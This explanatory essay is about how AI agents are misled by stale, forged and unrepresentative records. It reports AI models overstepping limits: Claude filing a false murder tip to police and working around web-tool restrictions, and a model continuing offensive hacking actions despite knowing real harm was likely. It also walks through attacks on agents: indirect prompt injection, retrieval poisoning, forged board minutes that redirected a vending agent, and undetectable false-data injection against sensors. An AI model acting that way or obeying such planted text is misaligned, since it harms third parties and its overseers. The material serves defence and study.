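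An entry can also look out of date when it has just been confirmed. If a nurse recounts the doses this morning, finds forty again and leaves the entry alone, it still looks a month old. Database designers distinguish the period during which a fact holds (its valid time) from the moment when the system stored it (its transaction time). An agent also needs the time of the last observation, in a separate field that only a new observation can update. The STALE benchmark tests how language models handle outdated information, but even a model that handles it well cannot use a date that nobody stored.

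A desk review can cause the same trouble as the technician's stamp. If the reviewer reads the old entry, finds nothing odd and approves it again, the entry has a recent approval but still relies on an old observation.

### A school on a former naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Eleven days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the building a military target.

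The building was originally part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images that the newspaper examined show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The school's exact opening date is unclear, but by the day of the strike the site had looked like a school for about ten years.

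News of the war had just reached the school, and teachers were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars' *USIR260228a* (2026), an entry in the monitoring group's archive of civilian deaths, quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said that the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that room. Airwars records at least two missiles, while some other accounts give three.

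Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission gave the same two figures. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, replacing an earlier official figure of 168. Iranian state media have given higher numbers, including the 168 children and 14 adults that Cohen cites in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The lower counts are better supported because they are based on lists of names.

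### How the old label survived

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. In the age-of-information formula, the delay D for that observation was infinite. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

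The Decoder reports that people later reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns. If reviewers only reread the existing entry each time, revalidation would have made the label look more reliable without adding any information about the building.

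The age of the satellite images does not explain the mistake on its own. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that they were seven years old, but images from about 2019 would already have shown the fence, the entrances and the play area. It seems likelier that the label was older than the images and that nobody compared the two carefully. This fits Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, whose sources included former military officials. Albergotti writes that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in the imagery, and that reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the label.

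It is also unclear who was responsible for updating the entry. According to The Washington Post, every target in the database has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the paper that, for this target, it was probably either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. That may have been a sensible way to divide limited attention in peacetime. But when the war began, the navy became a top target, and errors in entries that had hardly mattered for years could now kill people.

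Some of the people involved apparently had warnings that the data were old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that prompted users to re-verify outdated intelligence. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, a missing date was not the problem, because the software tracked the age of the intelligence.

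Under US practice, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. It is not publicly known who approved the school as a target. One of The Washington Post's sources said the building was on the list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area and could not say whether the military had confused the school with the depot. The Decoder describes an optional further check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

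These accounts come largely from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026. Cohen writes that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April and that CENTCOM held on to it. CENTCOM had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this kind. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, but other sources said both could have gone ahead. In July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released a letter in which senators demanded the complete report and an unclassified version within a week. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections. Until the report is published, the causes described here rest on well-sourced journalism, not official findings.

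### What part did AI play?

The US military used the Maven Smart System in the campaign. This Palantir software combines surveillance, intelligence and other data for commanders. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative that began in 2017. The US version runs partly on Anthropic's language model Claude. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, also cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

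In March, officials nevertheless told The New York Times that investigators had considered AI as a cause, but that the strike probably reflected a common human error. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on an older target list. Albergotti went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school.

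By September the emphasis had shifted to a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry described these failures to Bloomberg, whose investigation Chennamkulath (2026) summarises in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also found that military records still labelled the school an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

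Others stress that people made the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call in Minab, though this was not a finding of the inquiry. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The officials in March were mainly explaining where the false label came from, and all the available evidence points to a database that people maintained. Bloomberg's sources were explaining why nobody caught the label, and Maven may well have contributed to that. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, argues that if Maven took in old DIA labels without verifying them, it did not create the error but may have given it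 "a false aura of analytical confidence". Human approval of the target does not refute this, because the approval was only as reliable as the information that person had.

It is unclear whether officers would have checked the site if Maven had been slower or if they had trusted it less. Warnings were reportedly bypassed, which suggests that haste alone might have been enough to prevent a check. The published evidence is not enough to separate the two causes, because both the software and the orders from above pushed towards speed.

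Albergotti's argument that AI could have prevented the strike also depends on what information the system had. A model given only the DIA's label cannot find the missing fact, but one that also receives recent images or searches public maps might. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want this kind of comparison done automatically, with people reviewing the anomalies, and the Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents.

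In a campaign this large, even a small error rate means many mistaken strikes. The Washington Post reports that CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. If, hypothetically, 1% of the entries for those targets had gone out of date in a way that mattered, that would be 55 mistaken strikes in twelve days.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict does not let an attacker simply rely on an old label. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Article 52 defines a military objective by "the circumstances ruling at the time", so the building's present use is decisive. It also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol,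 but Just Security treats these rules as customary law, which also binds states outside the protocol.

Which precautions are feasible depends on time, resources and conditions. An officer under fire who has thirty seconds can verify less than a planner with months to prepare. Just Security argues that Minab was among the easier targets to verify, because the building was fixed, the data were years out of date and ordinary satellite images showed the change. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls the apparent reliance on outdated intelligence a serious violation. The military's strongest defence is the pressure of a war's first hours, together with the US position that a reasonable, good-faith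 belief in a target's lawfulness is enough. But the planners had prepared target lists long before the war, so whether the belief was reasonable depends on what they could have checked in that time.

Just Security reads the US military's joint targeting manual as setting a similar standard. On that reading, the manual requires current data and a review of all intelligence sources, so officers must not simply accept a classification inherited from a database. Legal review cannot make up for a missing check, because a lawyer who sees only the stale label will find the target lawful.

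Whether the strike was also a war crime is more contested. Just Security argues that a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, would require intent and knowledge, and that an error from a stale database falls well short of that if nobody in the chain knew about the school. It considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, since that offence can rest on negligence. In September, however, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that it was a war crime (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). EconoTimes gives the charge as making a civilian object the object of an attack, while Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes the mission on indiscriminate attacks.

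The warnings that CNN's sources described are relevant to this disagreement but do not settle it. They seem to have been about the age of the intelligence in general, not the presence of a school. A commander who ignores such a warning knows that some entries are probably wrong but not which ones. Ignoring the warning makes it harder to argue that the military did everything feasible, but it does not mean the commander knew that a particular building was full of children.

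### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

During the Kosovo war in 1999, a US airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The New York Times, which compared the strike with Minab, attributes it to outdated maps and poor work at the CIA, which mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin.

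The label in Minab had once been true, whereas in 1999 the CIA identified the wrong building, and its old maps did not reveal the mistake. A rule that flagged old target entries might have caught the Minab error but not necessarily the CIA's, because a new entry can be based on an old map. In both cases, officers used another agency's data without verifying it themselves. The 1999 planners assumed that the CIA had already checked the site.

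## Forged records: false entries, altered feeds and tampered sensors

The Minab school was mislabeled by mistake, but a forger falsifies a record deliberately and can pick the value that will make an agent do what the forger wants. Honest errors are sometimes absurd enough to be noticed, whereas a competent forger chooses plausible values.

In the earlier example of a weekend freeze, an in-range entry on Monday lowered the chance that the vaccines had frozen from 10% to 6.3%. Suppose that a staff member who fears blame writes an in-range temperature after every freeze. The chance is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.891), or about 10%, so the entry gives the agent no useful information. An agent that doesn't account for forgery will still lower its estimate to 6.3%.

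A forger can tamper with a sensor's surroundings, a signal in transit, a stored entry, or a document that the agent later retrieves. Most checks cover only some of these points. Locking the database, for instance, does not stop someone from warming a thermometer by hand.

### Two warm evenings in Paris

On 15 April 2026, the temperature at the French weather service's Charles de Gaulle airport station reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall. Then it rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, settled bets on Paris weather using the station's daily high. One trader had bet $119 on a high above 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering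 after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Euronews (2026) describes a similar jump of 4 °C in twelve minutes on 6 April. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million.

The weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. It told DL News that it based the complaint on an analysis of the sensor data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". A French weather association suspected a betting scam, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim). In late April the authorities were still investigating and had not said who did it or how. The popular theory that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter comes from online forums.

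An agent that asked for the day's high on 15 April would have received only 21.9 °C. The number was a real reading from an official station, so a check on its origin would have found nothing wrong. The twelve-minute jump was suspicious, but it disappears when software reduces a day of readings to its maximum.

Comparison with other stations gave stronger evidence. Michigan Public cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather company HD Rain and reported the odd data to Météo-France, noticed that humidity had plunged at about the same time. Warming air by 5 °C without adding water lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so the plunge suggests that warm air reached the instruments and would be harder to explain if someone had only changed the temperature in the data. But a natural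 gust of warm, dry air would have the same effect, so the humidity reading is better evidence that any tampering happened at the instruments than that there was tampering at all.

Hallali was watching the station for clients with parametric insurance, which pays out when a reading meets a set condition and requires no proof of loss. An agent could easily handle such payments, but it would be as vulnerable to false readings as the betting contracts were.

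### False positions at sea

Larger ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Companies collect these messages into feeds that an AI agent working for a port or an insurer might read. The position normally comes from the ship's satellite-navigation receiver. A forger can imitate the satellite signals (spoofing) so that the receiver calculates a wrong position, which the ship then broadcasts without the crew intending to deceive anyone. A forger can also send a false AIS message about a ship whose instruments are working correctly.

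A false AIS message and a spoofed receiver look the same to the agent, which sees a ship in the wrong place with a plausible course and speed. But they need different checks. A call to the captain would expose a false AIS message, whereas a captain with a spoofed receiver might just repeat the wrong position.

In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. The webcams were an independent channel because they did not depend on the AIS messages. An agent could have checked the tracks for impossible speeds or jumps, but this catches only careless forgeries.

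Authentication helps with part of the problem. Galileo, the European satellite-navigation system, lets suitable receivers verify that its navigation data are genuine. This makes invented data easier to reject, but a forger can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, which shifts the calculated position. Galileo's check also doesn't cover AIS messages, so those can still be falsified.

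### Changed entries in a database

Suppose someone with a valid login changes a refrigerator reading from 9.1 °C to 5.1 °C, or changes a stock count from forty doses to zero so that the agent orders vaccine the person can steal. Either entry would look normal to the agent. If the temperature logger keeps its own copy of the readings, comparing it with the record would expose the first change, unless the forger also tampered with the logger. A nurse who counts the vials would expose the second. A digital signature or a history of changes can reveal a later edit, but not a value that was already false when an authorised person entered it.

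### Do the readings fit together?

The Paris spike stood out because other stations disagreed with it. Operators of power grids turned this kind of comparison into a routine test long ago. A control room cannot directly measure everything it needs to know about its grid. Its software therefore estimates the state x, a list of n numbers that describe the voltage at each junction, from a list z of m meter readings. In a simplified linear model,

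z = Hx + e

where H is a table of numbers calculated from the layout and electrical properties of the lines. Multiplying H by a state gives the readings which that state would produce, and e is the measurement error. The grid has more meters than unknowns, so the readings can contradict one another.

The software looks for the state that fits the readings best, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared differences. If all the meters are equally precise, this estimate is

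x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz.

The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that the best estimate cannot account for. If it is larger than a threshold, the software reports bad data.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how a forger could get past this test. Let c be the error that the forger wants to put into the operators' estimate, and suppose the forger adds Hc to the readings. Since (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀHc = c, the estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

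(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. The false readings contradict one another no more than the true ones did, because they are what the meters would have shown if the grid had really been in the other state.

The same effect can occur with two thermometers in one refrigerator. The only unknown is the temperature, and both thermometers should show it, so H is a column of two ones and the best estimate is the average. Suppose the refrigerator is at about 9 °C, which is too warm for vaccine.

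| | Thermometer A (°C) | Thermometer B (°C) | Estimate (°C) | Residuals (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | +0.1, −0.1 |
| A lowered by 2 °C | 7.1 | 8.9 | 8.0 | −0.9, +0.9 |
| Both lowered by 2 °C | 7.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 | +0.1, −0.1 |

If each thermometer has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, untampered readings differ by more than 0.83 °C only 5% of the time. An agent could raise an alarm when the difference exceeds that threshold. Lowering A's reading alone by 2 °C leaves the two readings 1.8 °C apart and sets off the alarm, although the alarm does not show which thermometer is wrong. Lowering both readings by 2 °C keeps them 0.2 °C apart, so the agent concludes that the refrigerator is at 7.0 °C, and the agreement between the thermometers seems to confirm it.

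The test is still useful against a forger who can alter only one thermometer. Lowering A by 1 °C gives readings of 8.1 °C and 8.9 °C, which do not set off the alarm, but the estimate falls only to 8.5 °C, still above the limit. Any change to A large enough to bring the estimate down to 8 °C would set off the alarm.

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that control of any m − n + 1 meters on a grid is enough for the forger. The other n − 1 meters must keep their true readings, which puts n − 1 conditions on c. Since c has n components, some nonzero c satisfies them all. For the refrigerator, m − n + 1 is two, so the forger needs both thermometers.

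The attack is harder in practice than in theory. Liu, Ning and Reiter demonstrated it only in simulations of standard test grids. The forger has to know H, which operators do not publish and which changes whenever they switch a line on or off. Real grids are also not exactly linear, so an addition calculated from a slightly wrong H will usually leave some trace in the residual. A forger faces no such difficulty with a refrigerator, because anyone can guess that two thermometers in the same place should agree.

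With one sensor and one unknown, the estimate equals the reading and the residual is always zero, so the test cannot detect anything. Polymarket settled its Paris bets on a single sensor, according to Euronews. On 19 April it switched to data from Le Bourget, another Paris airport. Someone would now have to tamper with a different station, but if the contracts still use only one station, there is no second reading to contradict a false one.

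### Which meters to protect

Rakesh Bobba and colleagues replied to the attack a year later, in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010). They showed that operators can rule out undetectable changes of the form Hc by protecting a well-chosen subset of the meters. Write H_P for the rows of H that belong to the protected meters. The forger cannot change those readings, so c has to satisfy

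H_P c = 0.

If the protected readings alone determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0, and the forger cannot make an undetectable change. Otherwise, at least one nonzero c remains. The operators therefore need to protect at least n meters, and n are enough if their readings determine the whole state.

Suppose an agent watches two refrigerators with two thermometers in each, and the clinic can afford to protect only two of the four. If it protects both thermometers in one refrigerator, the other is still vulnerable to the 2 °C shift. Protecting one thermometer in each refrigerator guards both against the shift, because any large change to an unprotected thermometer makes it disagree with the protected one. Small changes can still go undetected if they keep the disagreement below the threshold.

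It is hard to make a sensor "protected" in the mathematical sense, which requires that nobody can change the number that reaches the estimate by any route. Encrypting a thermometer's transmissions doesn't stop someone from heating the air around its probe, as someone seems to have done in Paris. A clinic would also need a locked case and occasional inspections, and it could use a test signal to check whether the feed still responds to the refrigerator. It is hard to rule out someone heating the air around a weather station in an open field, so a contract that depends on its readings probably needs data from several stations some distance apart.

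### False facts and hidden instructions

Documents are harder to test in this way because nothing like H connects them. Physics determines how the flows on two power lines must relate, but a supplier's email and a recall notice can disagree for many innocent reasons.

Documents can contain instructions as well as false information, a danger that thermometer readings mostly do not bring. Suppose the vaccine agent retrieves a notice about a batch that a clinic has set aside. The notice might falsely state that the manufacturer has cleared the batch for use, or it might tell the agent to send the clinic's stock list to a stranger. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) calls the second kind of attack indirect prompt injection. It is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the retrieved documents as one stretch of text, and it may follow commands from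 either.

Most defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from following commands in the documents it reads. Developers can train the model to ignore such commands, or scan the text for them before the model reads it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a stricter arrangement called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any untrusted document. Another model, which has no tools, reads the documents and extracts the values the program needs. These values cannot add steps to the program, and rules limit where the program may send them.

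Now suppose the manager asks the agent to release the batch if the manufacturer has cleared it. The program looks for the notice, the reading model correctly extracts "cleared", and the agent releases vaccine that may be spoiled. The defence has worked as designed, since the notice gave no orders and the agent did what the manager asked. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL also cannot stop an attack that only makes a summary of an email inaccurate.

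False facts can mislead an AI system without any accompanying commands, so removing commands from its records doesn't prevent false answers. For *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues planted texts in databases that question-answering systems searched before replying. With five planted texts per question in a database of millions, the systems gave the false answer the researchers wanted about 90% of the time.

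To catch the false notice, the agent has to check the claim, for example by contacting the manufacturer at an address it already had, not one printed in the notice. That check would miss a hidden instruction in a notice whose facts are all true, so an agent that reads outside documents needs defences against both false claims and hidden instructions.

### The forged board papers

In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let an agent named Claudius run a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers on Slack. Joanna Stern described the results in the newspaper that December. After the journalists talked Claudius into giving its goods away, the companies added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep the business profitable.

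A reporter then presented a document purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit company meant to bring fun to the newsroom. She also supplied minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and halted sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, and the two agents discussed it. Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine was free again. The business ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

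The minutes reported a vote, but they also worked as an instruction, because a real vote would have bound both agents. A filter that looks for commands might have let them through because they were worded as a report. Setting in software who could change prices or suspend the chief executive would have been safer, because no document could then have authorized either. Claudius could also have asked Andon Labs whether the company had a board.

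The trial does not show how often agents fall for forged documents in ordinary business, because the journalists were trying hard to break Claudius. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suspected that the long message history had made Claudius lose track of its priorities. If so, the same forged minutes might not have fooled it on the first day.

### A false tip to the police

Agents can also create false records that other people have to deal with. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about homicides. Claude filled in the form, saying it might have information about a murder listed there, although it had none, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

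The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after Claude had sent it. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, sorts Claude's unintended actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. The forms matter most here because they leave entries in someone else's records. Besides the police tip, Claude models also filed visa forms during tests, according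 to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026).

Nothing in Fortune's account suggests that Claude thought the police site was part of a test. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the case of the data behind a fee better than the tip, because the public account of the tip includes no restriction that Claude had to work around. With the tip, Claude may have treated completing the form as completing the task.

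A separate Anthropic report, published in September 2026, describes confusion between a test and the real world during hacking exercises. Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation, but their actions reached the real internet. Confusion was not the whole explanation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, even as it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

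Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the October cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, the spam filter helped limit the impact, but it checks whether a message looks like junk, not whether it is true. A more detailed false tip might have reached a detective, or an agent that sorts tips for detectives, and would have looked like a tip from any member of the public. The police could identify this tip as false because the developer found it and told them. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models.

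## Unrepresentative records: true entries that give a false picture

The Philadelphia police's tip records would give a misleading picture of crime even if every tip were true, because people do not report everything they see. Many of the records an agent reads are misleading in the same way, because they leave out events that nobody had a reason to record.

### How entries get into the records

Some people report more than others. A clinic with a spare clerk sends its stock report on time, while a short-staffed clinic, which may also have the worse refrigerator, sends it late or not at all. If the vaccine agent averages the reports it receives, the result mainly reflects the well-run clinics. *Methodological challenges in studying disease processes using observational cohort data* describes a similar problem with health records, which are often tied to billing and over-represent insured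 people and people in poor health.

What prompts a measurement also affects what the records show, since doctors order tests when they suspect something. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with a life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. A researcher who keeps only the patients with plenty of data therefore gets an unusually sick group.

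Some information is also easier to digitise. A logger sends its temperatures straight to a database, while a nurse's note about a sticking refrigerator door stays on paper. Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* that staff record health data mainly to manage the care of individual patients, which limits the data's other uses.

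An agent that searches a large collection reads only what the search ranks highest. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with 1,000 questions and ten web pages for each, then gradually added up to twenty AI-written articles per question, based on those pages. When the AI-written articles made up 67% of the collection, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed near 70%, so someone who tested only the answers would not have noticed the change in the evidence.

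### How far off is the average?

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much such selection distorts an average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives each member of a population a value G and a marker R, which is 1 if the member is in the records and 0 if not. Let E stand for an average over the whole population and f for the fraction recorded, so that E(R) = f. The average of the recorded values is E(RG)/f, and it misses the true average by

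E(RG)/f − E(G) = Cov(R, G)/f.

The covariance is the correlation ρ between R and G times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and if σ is that of G, then

error = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ.

This identity is exact because it is only algebra, and it holds for any selection method as long as the recorded values are correct.

Suppose an agent wants to know what share of a million children have had a vaccine, and it has records for 100,000 of them. The error in its estimate is ρ√((1−f)/f) standard deviations, where f is the fraction of children with records and ρ is the correlation between having a record and being vaccinated. Here f is 0.1, so the square root is 3, and if ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.15 standard deviations. A random sample of n children has a typical error of about 1/√n standard deviations, which equals 0.15 when n is about 44. The 100,000 records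 therefore give about as accurate an estimate as 44 children picked at random.

A correlation of only 0.05 can do this. Suppose that half the children are vaccinated, so σ is 0.5. The correlation is then 0.05 if the records include 11.5% of the vaccinated children and 8.5% of the others, a difference that nobody at the clinics would notice. In the records, 57.5% of the children are vaccinated. The usual formula for the margin of error gives ±0.3 percentage points, so an agent that relied on it would be almost certain of an answer that is 7.5 points too high. Meng uses the name "Big Data Paradox" for this effect, in which more data makes people surer of a wrong answer.

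In a large population, even a much smaller correlation can greatly reduce a sample's accuracy. Using a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

An agent cannot calculate ρ from its records, because R is 1 for everyone in them. It needs an outside figure for the true average, and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) cautions that errors in that figure carry over into the estimate of ρ.

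### Three surveys of the same vaccination campaign

The CDC collected counts of the COVID-19 vaccine doses given in the United States, which provided such an outside figure. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a dose.

| Survey | Whom it could reach | Typical number of answers | Error by mid-May 2021 |
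|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Households with a known mobile number or email address | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A panel recruited by post | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

Both large surveys overestimated vaccination, and their margins of error were far too narrow to include the CDC figure. The small survey's margins of error included it in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey received 250,000 responses a week, but its estimate was only about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

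Ipsos, which ran the smallest survey, put the most effort into reaching people. It recruited its panel from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members without internet at home. The Census Bureau could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which it had a phone number or an email address.

All three surveys weighted their answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race. In late March, people with no schooling beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of US adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the error. But the Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still off by 14 points.

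CDC's counts also had delays and gaps, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming errors of 5% or 10% in the counts. Errors of that size would not explain a gap of 17 points. A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that Meng's framework does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias, and that it cannot show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The second objection matters because the Facebook survey's stated purpose was to compare times, places and groups, and comparing two dates cancels out a constant bias. But the bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. The survey's ranking of the states barely agreed with CDC's in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) but agreed fairly well in May (0.78).

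### When the act of recording is itself evidence

The choice of what to record can also provide information. Researchers studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals. They compared how well a test's result and its timing (the time of day, day of the week and frequency with which doctors ordered it) predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. In 118 of 174 tests, the timing predicted survival better than the result. Timing can be informative because a doctor who orders a blood count at three in the morning, for example, is probably worried about the patient.

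The vaccine agent could reason the same way. If a nurse who normally takes two readings a day enters a third late on Saturday night, something probably prompted it, even if the reading is a safe 5 °C. A gap can be a warning too, because a power cut that warms the refrigerator may also stop the logger. An agent that fills the gap with the week's average assumes the gap had nothing to do with the temperature.

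Such clues depend on local habits. Once the clinic installs a logger that takes a reading every five minutes, a reading on Saturday night is no longer a clue, and an agent that learned the old pattern will raise false alarms.

### When actions decide what gets recorded

An agent can also cause the selection. Suppose it asks nurses to inspect the refrigerators that have failed most often. The nurses find more failures in these refrigerators than in others, partly because they inspect them more often, so the agent sends the nurses back. Refrigerators that nobody inspects appear reliable.

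Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this loop in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, one colour per area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next added ball belongs to area A is

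n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

The number of balls represents how often the officer visits, so the formula counts past visits as if they were crimes. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. Starting from equal numbers of balls, B gets the next one 52% of the time. Every extra ball brings more visits to B, and Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run B gets all the visits. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split is random, with probabilities that depend on the balls in the urn at the start.

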